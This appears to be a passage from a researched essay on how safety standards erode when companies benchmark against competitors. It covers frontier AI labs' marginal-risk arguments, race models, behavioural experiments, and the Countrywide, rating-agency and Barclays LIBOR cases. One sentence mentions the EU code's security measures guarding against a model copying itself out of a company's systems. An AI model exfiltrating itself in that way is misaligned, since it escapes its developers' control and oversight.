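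A baseline from a fixed year gives a company a stable point of comparison. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that it could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors are less careful, and that companies may be unable to keep to it without a shared standard. A fixed baseline also doesn't account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

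A company that uses its own previous model as the baseline learns what the new release changes, but it treats all the risk from earlier releases as already accepted. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if the baseline is a competitor's model, an irresponsible developer could shift it for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

A company might sensibly use different baselines for different purposes, but it should at least state which one it is using, because "our model adds little risk" could refer to any row of the table. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent on this point. By contrast, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries judge their systems against acceptance criteria with a stable baseline.

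### How other rules handle comparisons

Other industries do compare new products with existing ones. A well-known principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as those already running. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for guided transport, explains how French law applies a version of this principle to metros and trams.

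A builder can show that a new tram line is safe by comparing it with an existing line, which must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety fault. The builder must understand the existing line thoroughly, identify every difference between the two, and take account of any improvement in technical standards since the older line opened. State inspectors must accept the choice. STRMTG states that matching an unsafe system can't justify opening a new one.

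STRMTG also rejects a better argument about total risk than Larch's. A new tram line may get people out of their cars, so it could reduce deaths overall even if it were less safe than other trams. STRMTG does not let builders count that benefit, because it believes that doing so would inevitably make future systems less safe.

The French rule takes a system with a good safety record as its minimum standard, while a competitor clause lets a company relax its own safeguards because a competitor's are weak. Williams and colleagues remark that it's hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

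The European Commission's code for AI models is less clear. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if the large-scale risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. This wording seems to limit each model's own risk, whatever competitors sell, but each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether those criteria may use a competitor's model as the baseline. They found six companies whose frameworks compare risk with competitors' models. The answer matters for five of them because they have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The sixth, Meta, is not on the list.

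The code does allow a company to do less work, such as skipping independent testing, on a model that is similar to a "safe reference model", which can be a competitor's. An appendix, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets the conditions. The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, and there must be no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The company must also know the model's design, abilities and safeguards in detail. Larch would rarely know that much about a competitor's private model, and a model chosen for its weak safeguards would be a poor candidate anyway.

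### Where the argument succeeds

Larch's case is much stronger if the competitor has published its model's weights. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards from their copies. Larch can also download the model and test its capabilities and safeguards instead of guessing at them.

Under these conditions the argument works best for protection against theft. A thief gains little by stealing Larch's weights if a better model is free. For this reason, the European Commission's code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one downloadable model. Companies can then spend the money protecting something more valuable.

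Even this exemption may be a little too broad. A model that is worse overall could still be better at one dangerous task. The code's security measures also guard against a model copying itself out of the company's systems, and a competitor's downloadable model does not prevent that.

The argument is also fairly strong when applied to filters on information that a downloadable model supplies just as well. Filters slow down legitimate researchers and take up engineers' time. If nearly everyone the filters stop can easily get the same help elsewhere, as in the bottom row of the misuse table, Larch could reasonably decide to spend that time on a safeguard that prevents more harm. It still has to check that the people it is worried about can easily run the downloadable model.

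Williams and colleagues mention a similar argument about biology. If several laboratories already study a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen creates a danger that didn't exist before. But those laboratories are strictly regulated. *marginal risk is bs* instead describes a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering that another laboratory is equally careless would not make the first one safer. Knowledge of a virus is hard to take back once others have it, but each careless laboratory adds its own chance of a leak.

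### How small increases add up

Suppose the world faces a 2% annual chance of some catastrophe, and ten companies each consider it acceptable to add less than one percentage point. Each releases a model that adds 0.8 points. If the additions sum, the risk rises to 10%, though every company has kept to its own limit.

*marginal risk is bs* points out that a single company can do the same thing by moving in small steps. One release that added four points would break the limit, but five releases that each added 0.8 would pass if Larch compared each model with the one before. If it measured from the original 2% instead, the second release would fail because the combined increase would be 1.6 points.

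The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It can happen even if every company assesses its competitors correctly and nobody lowers a safeguard in response to anyone else. A company can detect it only by tracking the total risk as well as the risk it adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore recommends that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. This would require them to decide in advance how much risk is too much. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

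## Why can safety standards fall when each company follows the others?

If each company sets its safeguards slightly below what it believes the others have, the standard can fall a long way without anyone deciding that it should.

### A simple matching rule

Suppose that Larch and its four competitors all test every new model for 10 weeks. Once a year, each company sets its testing period at 95% of the average of the other four. In the first year they all cut to 9.5 weeks. The average is now 9.5, so a year later they cut to just over 9. After ten years they test for 6 weeks, and after 20 years for about 3.6.

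After t years, the testing period is 10 × m^t weeks, where m is the share of the others' average that each company aims for. No company in this example ever makes a large cut, and each can truthfully say every year that its testing is close to the industry average. But the formula doesn't depend on how much testing the models need, so the cuts continue even after the tests have become too short to catch serious problems. This is a slow race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their standards in response to one another.

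### Which rules are stable?

If every company matches the others' average exactly, the average stays at 10 weeks until something disturbs it, and then nothing brings it back. If one company rushes a launch and tests for only 5 weeks one year, the average falls to 9 weeks and stays there, even if that company goes back to copying the others the next year.

The result is worse if companies copy each other only downwards. Suppose the five companies start with 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 weeks of testing. Each year, any company above the average of the others cuts its testing to that average, and companies below it add none. After ten years, all five test for less than four and a half weeks. If they match the company with the shortest testing instead of the average, all five are at 4 weeks after one year.

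Companies disclose little about their testing, so mistaken estimates can also lower the standard. If each company tries to match the others exactly but underestimates their testing by 10%, the testing period falls to 3.5 weeks in ten years. Even unbiased mistakes lower the standard if companies match the least careful competitor. Suppose Larch's four competitors all test for 10 weeks, and each of Larch's estimates is equally likely to be a week too low or a week too high. There is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one estimate will be 9 weeks, and Larch will cut its own testing to match.

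Companies can stop the fall by relying partly on their own judgement. Suppose each thinks 10 weeks is right, and gives that view a weight of 20% and the 95% rule a weight of 80%. The period then falls but settles at about 8.3 weeks.

| Each company's rule (average at the start: 10 weeks) | Testing after ten years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the others' average | 6.0 weeks | Keeps falling |
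| Exactly the others' average | 10 weeks | Holds, but one shock can move it for good |
| 105% of the others' average | 16.3 weeks | Rises until the cost becomes too high |
| The others' average, underestimated by 10% | 3.5 weeks | Keeps falling |
| The others' average, but only downwards | 4 to 4.4 weeks | Settles at the least careful company's level |
| 80% the first rule, 20% own judgement | 8.4 weeks | Settles at 8.3 weeks |

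### When does it pay to be careful?

The matching rule doesn't explain why a company would aim below the average, but *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) offers a reason. If being first to market brings customers, data and staff, a company can improve its position by moving resources from safety to speed. Its competitors then have a reason to do the same. If they all do, they end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier products.

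This argument assumes that being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios.

Even if a company does gain from speed, it could be in either of two quite different situations. The table ranks the outcomes for Larch, with 4 as the best, and the competitor ranks its own outcomes the same way.

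| Larch | Competitor | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fully | Tests fully | 3 | 4 |
| Cuts testing | Tests fully | 4 | 3 |
| Cuts testing | Cuts testing | 2 | 2 |
| Tests fully | Cuts testing | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Larch does better by cutting its testing, whatever its competitor does. The competitor reasons the same way, so both cut and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested fully. Trust doesn't help, because Larch would cut even if it were certain that its competitor wouldn't. The payoffs have to change. If a fine or a lawsuit took 1.5 points from any company that cut its testing, full testing would become the better choice for each company, whatever the other did.

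In the assurance game, Larch prefers to test fully as long as its competitor does too. It cuts testing only because it fears being the only careful one. If the numbers measure how much Larch gains, and p is the chance that the competitor tests fully, then full testing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) and cutting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Full testing is better when p is more than one half. If being careful alone were less of a disadvantage, so that the 1 in the bottom row rose to 1.5, full testing would be better when p is more than one third.

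Askell and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to identify what makes cooperation more likely: trust, a large shared gain if everyone is careful, a large shared loss if nobody is, a small loss from being careful alone, and a small gain from taking advantage of others' care. They also argue that cooperation is more likely in real competition than in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Companies interact repeatedly, so they can reward each other's restraint and retaliate when someone cuts corners, which can make the situation more like an assurance game. But reward and retaliation work only if companies can tell whether their competitors kept to the agreement, which is hard to judge because "careful" has no sharp boundary.

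The difference between the two games affects how to judge a chief executive who says Larch can't hold back alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the claim correctly describes Larch's interests and is a good argument for regulation. In an assurance game it may also be true, but saying it can help to make it true, because competitors who hear that Larch expects everyone to cut testing have less reason to test fully. Askell and colleagues, who treat companies as if only profit mattered to them, similarly warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling.

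### What if a disaster would ruin everyone?

The game AI companies are playing may depend on how dangerous their products are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to improve their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced company's technology is ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

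Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its competitor's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single disaster rate, λ, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and they can't sustain a lasting agreement to keep pace with safety.
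- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Each company races if the other always races, and paces if the other does.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing isn't, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its competitor never does.

The middle case is an assurance game. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so λ, at 0.9, lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If the companies start level, each would earn about 16% more by pacing together than by racing. But a company with a small lead that slows down until its competitor catches up earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing on, if the competitor races throughout. That small loss can be enough to keep both companies racing, even though they would gain much more by pacing together.

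Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.9, they would be 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger would be enough to make pacing stable. Secrecy works against pacing because a company can build a bigger lead if it improves its models internally for some time before its competitor notices and responds. In the middle case, pacing may survive only if that delay is short enough.

In this model, the companies hold back only when the danger to themselves is large, so a disaster that killed many people but left both businesses intact would give them no reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to society. The model also assumes that both companies know the risk. A real company that underestimated it could race even when its own interests favoured restraint. The model includes only two companies, and according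 to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed.

### Students sharing a common pool

Experiments can show whether people follow something like the 95% rule. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, put 140 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A student could keep a token or put it into a common pool. Every token in the pool paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so it earned the group 1.6 but returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it. The students played ten rounds, with new groups each time, and guessed what the others would contribute.

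In a separate part of the experiment, each student stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 23% gave nothing no matter what the others gave.

Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 a round in all six sessions. Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations suggest that this happened because students matched each other imperfectly, rather than because some were free riders. When every student was replaced with an identical conditional cooperator who followed the average rule, contributions fell almost as they had before, except that they levelled off towards the end. When everyone was made to match the others perfectly, contributions stayed at about 8. The students did come to expect less of each other, but only because contributions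 were falling.

Contributions fell because most students only partly matched the others. On average, their stated rule was to give 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times the others' average contribution. If everyone in a group followed that rule exactly, contributions would settle at about 1.7 tokens out of 20. The mechanism is the same as in the testing example, but m is much smaller and a small fixed contribution stops the fall just above zero.

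*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which 338 people competed in pairs in a simulated AI race. In each round, they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward but raised their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

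The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one, and falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the results need confirming. But they suggest that people in a race respond to each other more than to the size of the risk.

### Frugal households and petrified wood

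In both of those experiments, people could gain money by being less cooperative or less safe. But information about what others do can change behaviour even when nobody is competing. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, read the electricity meters of 287 households in San Marcos, California, and left notes on their doors. Each note gave the household's use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. Half the households also got a hand-drawn face, happy if they had used less than average and sad if they had used more.

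Among households whose notes had no face, heavy users cut their use from 21.47 to 20.25 kilowatt-hours a day, but frugal households increased theirs from 10.38 to 11.27, a rise of almost 9%. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so the notes brought the households closer together without saving much electricity. Among frugal households whose notes had a happy face, use rose only from 10.34 to 10.58, which could easily have been chance. The pattern was much the same over the following three weeks.

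Every group received a note. Some frugal households may just have had an unusually low fortnight and then gone back to normal, but that can't easily explain why the households that got a happy face barely changed, since they should have gone back to normal too.

Energy companies later combined the average with approval in home energy reports, which they sent out on a large scale. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018), in a retrospective under the same title, report that these cut electricity use by 2% to 5% on average across more than 100 programmes, many with proper control groups. However, they also report that politically conservative heavy users who showed no sign of supporting environmental causes used more electricity after getting the reports, perhaps because they didn't want to resemble the people they were being compared with.

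The petrified wood experiment is more famous, but its evidence is weaker. Visitors to Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park were stealing an estimated ton or more of fossilised wood a month, and the park's signs drew attention to the losses. For *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006), Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues put marked pieces of wood along three paths and rotated four signs at the entrances over five weeks. In that time, 2,655 people visited.

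| Sign | Pieces stolen |
|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 7.92% |
| Please leave the wood | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 1.67% |

Cialdini and colleagues showed that a clear request not to steal worked much better than a sign saying that many people do. They never measured theft without a sign, so the experiment can't show that telling visitors about theft makes them steal, although people often cite it as proof of that. The difference between the two signs about past visitors could also have been chance. The numbers are small too, since 7.92% was 19 pieces of wood and 1.67% was five.

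A similar study in California did include a comparison without a sign. According to a guide from the Land and Water Partnership, 30.9% of hikers left the trail when there was no sign, 18.7% when a sign said that many past visitors had done so, and about 5% when a sign asked them not to. Even the badly worded sign was better than none. These studies suggest that people can still publicise how often companies weaken their commitments, but that they should also say clearly that it isn't acceptable.

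### Can students, households and visitors stand for companies?

They can show that a mechanism exists in people, and people run companies, but they can't show how strong it is in a company with a board, lawyers and investors.

Some differences make the experiments too pessimistic. The Zurich students were anonymous and changed groups every round, so they couldn't build a reputation, talk to each other or punish anyone. AI companies know who their competitors are and compete with them for years. Fischbacher and Gächter cite other experiments in which communication and punishment kept contributions up. A company can also pay experts to work out how much testing a model needs, while a household has little idea how much electricity is reasonable to use.

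Other differences suggest the effect could be stronger among companies. A frugal household loses nothing if its neighbours use more electricity, but a careful company may lose customers and staff to a careless one. The students also learned the true total in their group after every round, whereas companies have to estimate what others do and have an incentive to underestimate it. Most of these experiments lasted a few weeks at most, and none involved decisions that could endanger the public. Evidence from lending and credit rating, where real companies followed each other, is a better guide to how large the effect can be.

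### Racing to the top

Companies can also raise their standards in response to one another, in a race to the top. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company was founded partly on this idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

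In the matching model, if four companies each aim for 95% of the others' average testing time, the fifth can stop the decline by testing for about 21% longer than they do. It must do this every year, and the others must include it in their average. If they match the least careful company instead, the fifth company has no influence.

Amodei's mechanism is most plausible for practices that recruits can see and care about, and that competitors can easily copy. It should work less well for how many weeks a company spends on a test or how well it protects model weights, because outsiders can't easily check these. Customers can't easily check them either, which weakens the market reward for safety that Askell and colleagues describe.

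Competition may also affect some parts of the industry more than others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several that compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the product sellers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making its model safer. Frontier AI companies are in the provider's position whenever other businesses build on their models.

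Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an interest in the conclusion. He doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them, so outsiders can't check whether those companies did more than express interest. The account is believable, though, because skilled researchers are scarce and a company that keeps losing them has good reason to ask why. It would still need to be checked against AI companies' records.

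Amodei doesn't claim that this force is enough by itself. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and admits that a company pulls others up most effectively when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, whatever its competitors did. But he wanted companies to limit the speed of AI progress together, with help from governments. Hosting evaluators barely reduces a company's lead, while a company that slows down alone could lose much of it. By November, though, he was describing first steps Anthropic had taken towards pacing without waiting for the others.

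## What happened when lenders, rating agencies and banks followed their competitors?

The financial crisis that began in 2007 left an unusually full record of companies copying each other, because investigators obtained their emails and phone recordings. In several of these, the people doing the copying called it risky or dishonest.

### Countrywide: any loan a competitor offered

Countrywide Financial, run by Angelo Mozilo, was the largest mortgage lender in the United States before the crisis. In June 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors, sued Mozilo and two other executives for fraud. The SEC's summary of its complaint, *Angelo Mozilo, David Sambol, and Eric Sieracki*, alleges that Countrywide followed what insiders called a "supermarket" strategy of widening its underwriting guidelines, the rules on who could borrow and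 on what terms, to match any product a competitor offered. Countrywide allegedly did this even when the competitor mainly served borrowers with poor credit records, and even when the loan broke Countrywide's own written guidelines.

This rule is more dangerous than copying the average lender, or even the laxest one. Suppose one lender accepts people with no deposit but checks their income and credit history. A second doesn't ask for proof of income but wants a good credit history and a 20% deposit. A third accepts people with bad credit histories, but only if they can prove their income and put down a deposit. If a lender matches all three and its staff start combining the weak terms, it can end up lending to someone with no deposit, no proof of income and a bad credit history, whom all three competitors would have turned away. The SEC alleged that Countrywide combined risks in this way.

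According to the International Business Times' *Countrywide exec warned about mortgage risks*, which quotes the lawsuit, Countrywide's chief risk officer, John McMurray, warned the company's president, David Sambol, in February 2007 that matching every competitor could expose Countrywide to the riskiest loans on the market. McMurray wrote that it might look to some people as if the company had ceded its standards to "whoever has the most liberal guidelines".

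Countrywide assured investors that it lent mainly to reliable borrowers and had avoided its competitors' excesses, according to the SEC (2010). It didn't defend its lending to them by pointing to those competitors. If the allegations are right, it privately followed the industry while publicly claiming to be better. If it had openly appealed to common practice, it would at least have told investors how far the guidelines had moved.

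The executives replied that investors already knew about the risky lending. Ricciardi's *Countrywide CEO Says SEC Admits Investors Knew About Risky Lending* reported that Mozilo's lawyers also accused the SEC of taking its evidence "seriously out of context". In September 2010 a federal judge, John Walter, refused to dismiss the case. GlobeSt's *Former Countrywide Execs to Stand Trial* (2010) reported that he found "genuine issues of material fact", which meant only that a jury should hear the evidence. National Mortgage News' *Mozilo's SEC Trial Set for October* quoted Walter as saying it remained to be seen whether the SEC could convince a jury.

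On 15 October, four days before the trial was due to start, the three executives settled. Mozilo agreed to pay a $22.5 million penalty and give up $45 million in gains, and accepted a lifetime ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The $45 million also settled a charge of insider trading. None of the three admitted or denied the allegations. No court has therefore ruled on the supermarket strategy. The SEC's complaint concerned what the executives allegedly hid from investors, not whether a lender may match its competitors.

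The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, concluded that Countrywide's executives had recognised by September 2004 that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences", and that they carried on. Six of the commission's ten members endorsed its findings and four dissented.

Rising house prices are probably part of the reason lenders loosened their terms. While prices rise, a borrower who can't keep up the payments can usually sell or refinance, so a bad loan rarely costs anyone much. A lender who expected prices to keep rising might have loosened its terms without looking at any competitor. Countrywide also sold many of its loans to investors, who would bear much of the loss. These explanations are compatible with the matching strategy. Rising prices made loose terms seem unlikely to cause large losses, and competitors' offers determined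 which terms Countrywide loosened next. McMurray's email is evidence that competitors' offers mattered, because he objected to the matching itself and not to a forecast of house prices.

The commission also blamed weak supervision, because the Federal Reserve had the power to set prudent standards for mortgages and didn't use it. In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that a borrower can repay. The detailed rules, which took effect in January 2014, require lenders to check income or assets against documents, even if their competitors don't. Bank of America had bought Countrywide in 2008, before these rules existed.

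### Rating agencies: the lowest cushion wins

Investors who bought mortgages in bulk usually did so through securities backed by thousands of loans, and they relied on credit rating agencies to judge the risk. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business, with Fitch a smaller third. The agencies' highest rating, AAA, meant losses were extremely unlikely.

A bank that creates such a security divides it into slices called tranches. The bottom tranches take the first losses, which protects the top one. The agency decides how much of this protection, known as credit enhancement, the top tranche needs for a AAA rating. If one agency requires 20%, a bank with $1 billion of mortgages can sell $800 million of AAA securities. If another requires 15%, the bank can sell $850 million. AAA tranches sell for more than lower-rated ones, so the bank prefers the second agency, and it is the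 bank that chooses the agency and pays its fee. The first agency can keep its 20% requirement and lose the work, or decide that 15% is enough.

Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, telling his directors in October 2007 that parts of the market punished quality. Banks, he said, gave work to whichever agency demanded the smallest cushion against losses for its top rating, and competition on this basis could put the whole financial system at risk. McDaniel was speaking after mortgage securities had begun to fail and had an interest in blaming the market, but he was also admitting to his own board that Moody's had faced pressure to lower its standards.

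A 2011 US Senate report was harsher. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, by the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 150 interviews and depositions. It concluded that the agencies had weakened their standards in what it called a race to the bottom, as each tried to win business by offering the most favourable rating.

Interviews and emails can show that staff felt pressure, but not how much it changed the ratings. Economists who have tried to measure this distinguish two ways a rating can end up too high. In rating shopping, a bank collects several opinions and publishes the most favorable one, so the rating can be too high even if no agency changes its opinion to follow another. In rating catering, an agency raises its own opinion to keep up with a competitor.

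Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, looked for signs of shopping and catering in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from other debts, often including slices of mortgage securities. If banks were only shopping, a slice rated AAA by two agencies should have been safer than a slice rated AAA by one, because two agencies had separately approved it. Investors believed this and paid extra for the second rating. Yet AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Griffin and colleagues also found that agencies raised ratings beyond what their own models supported when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

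The second result is more telling. Slices with two ratings might have defaulted more because banks sought a second rating for their most complicated deals. But it is harder to explain why an agency's departures from its own model would depend on its competitor's leniency, unless the agency was watching that competitor.

In contrast to Griffin and colleagues, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found evidence of shopping. Slices with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as they would be if banks had picked the most generous agency. The two results may both be right, because *Credit Rating Crisis* measured downgrades, whereas Griffin and colleagues counted defaults among AAA slices. Banks could have shopped for some deals while agencies catered to them on others. Shopping can't explain most of the failure, though, because more than 80% of slices had ratings from at least two agencies.

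*Credit Rating Crisis* puts much of the blame on statistical models that didn't allow for many borrowers defaulting at once. Suppose, for example, that a security contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the AAA slice loses money only if more than 15 default. If the loans default independently, the chance of that is about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a national housing slump, and that each loan has a 32% chance of default in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise. The average is still 5%, but in a slump more than 15 loans will almost certainly default, so the AAA slice now has a 1 in 10 chance of losing money.

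Agencies that shared this blind spot could all have given ratings that were far too high without copying each other or wanting anyone's business. The blind spot was probably the bigger cause of the losses, but it doesn't explain the upward adjustments that Griffin and colleagues found, since agencies applied those to whatever results their models produced.

Payment by the banks, another common explanation, can't be enough by itself, because issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s and the worst failures came decades later. Payment gives an agency a reason to please its client, but the client has leverage only if it can take its business to another agency. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) supports this. It found that as Fitch became a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings of companies and their bonds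 went up, matched the market's view of risk less closely, and became worse at predicting default.

The quality of ratings fell as competition increased, although regulators and legislators had long called for more competition in the industry. Becker and Milbourn offer several possible explanations. An agency may have less reason to protect its reputation when a good reputation no longer guarantees it work. The timing alone doesn't prove that Fitch caused the decline, and their results don't show that the older agencies copied Fitch's methods.

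Issuers still choose and pay the rating agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act created an office at the SEC to examine the agencies every year, and required regulators to stop writing credit ratings into their rules. Separate SEC rules require a bank that hires an agency to rate a complex security to give other agencies access to the same data, so that they can publish their own ratings without being hired. If an agency lowers its required cushion to win a deal, a competitor may therefore say so publicly.

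### Barclays: keeping its head below the parapet

The Barclays case has the clearest evidence of the three, because the bank's staff said on recorded phone lines that they were changing their figures to match those of other banks.

LIBOR, the London Inter-bank Offered Rate, set the interest on loans and other contracts worth more than $300 trillion. For dollar loans, 16 banks each submitted the rate at which they thought they could borrow from other banks that morning. The dollar rate was the average of the eight figures left after the four highest and four lowest were discarded. Under the rules, each bank had to submit its figure without reference to the others'. Agreement among the banks' figures was informative only if they followed that rule.

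But each bank's submissions were public, and in a crisis a high figure suggested that other banks didn't trust the bank that had submitted it. At the start of September 2007, Barclays' figures were the highest on the panel in three currencies, and a Bloomberg columnist asked what was happening at the bank. According to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, senior managers worried about the publicity, and less senior managers then told the staff who submitted the rates to lower them. One said that Barclays should not "stick its head above the parapet".

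On 29 November 2007, a Barclays employee who submitted the bank's LIBOR rates wanted to report 5.50% for one-month dollar loans. The offer Barclays could see in the market was higher, at 5.60%. But submitting 5.50% would have put Barclays 0.20 percentage points above the next highest bank, and a manager predicted an uproar. Barclays submitted 5.30%, the same as another bank. If the whole panel had understated the rate by 0.20 percentage points, someone who had lent $100 million for a month at LIBOR would have received about $17,000 too little.

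The instructions became blunter in March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. A manager confirmed that he wanted Barclays' figures exactly where the rest of the market was setting them. The figures changed within one working day:

| Length of loan | Barclays, 14 March | Barclays, 17 March | Banks with a higher figure, 14 March | Banks with a higher figure, 17 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
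| One month | 2.78% | 2.55% | 1 | 8 |
| Six months | 2.70% | 2.37% | 0 | 5 |
| Twelve months | 2.63% | 2.17% | 0 | 7 |

Some of the fall may reflect a real change in the market over the weekend, but that wouldn't explain why Barclays dropped so far down the ranking. On the Friday all three of Barclays' figures were among the four highest, so the LIBOR calculation excluded them. On the Monday all three were in the middle group, so Barclays' false figures counted towards the average.

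The submitters knew the rates were false. One wrote in December 2007 that Barclays and the other banks were contributing "patently false rates". In April 2008 another said he would pay about 2.98% to borrow that day but was going to submit 2.74%, and that he was "as guilty as hell". He also said he would have done the same as another bank, whose figure looked too low, if he had been in its position.

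Barclays still submitted higher, and perhaps more honest, rates than most of the panel. From September 2007 to the end of 2008, its three-month dollar figure was among the top four, or tied with one of them, 89% of the time. Managers treated this as a defence. In April 2008, one of them conceded to the regulator that you could call Barclays "guilty of being part of the pack", and described the bank as "clean in principle". But LIBOR asked for the rate Barclays would have to pay to borrow, so a figure below that rate was false even if it was closer to the truth than its competitors' figures.

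Barclays was in a difficult position, but that didn't justify submitting false figures to a benchmark that other people used to work out what they owed. Lending between banks for more than a night had almost stopped, so the right figure was often a guess. If Barclays had told the truth while others didn't, it would also have looked like the weakest bank on the panel at a time when looking weak could cause lenders to flee. That was a good reason to ask for a change in the rules, such as keeping individual figures secret for a while.

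Barclays complained about the other banks to regulators in London and New York and to the British Bankers' Association, the trade body that ran LIBOR. But in December 2007 its compliance department told the regulator that Barclays' own figures were within a reasonable range, without mentioning that managers were overruling a submitter. According to a Barclays note of the call, the official agreed that the approach seemed sensible. The trade body held a review in the summer of 2008 and declared that all the banks were confident in their figures. When Lehman Brothers failed that September, Barclays' managers began asking for lower figures again.

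Weak supervision better explains why this lasted so long than why it began. An internal audit, summarised in the Financial Services Authority's *FSA publishes its internal audit report*, found that submitting rates for LIBOR wasn't a regulated activity, and that the authority was preoccupied with keeping banks afloat. It concluded that the warnings staff received should have led them to consider the likelihood that banks were understating their rates.

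In June 2012 the Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million, and American authorities imposed another $360 million, according to the FSA's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings*. The penalties also covered a different kind of misconduct. For years, Barclays had changed its submissions at the request of its own traders, who had bet on small movements in the rate.

### What the UK Supreme Court decided

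The trader requests led to criminal trials. One jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, in 2015, and another convicted Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, in 2019. Palombo's case concerned EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro. Five UK Supreme Court judges unanimously quashed both convictions in July 2025, in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025).

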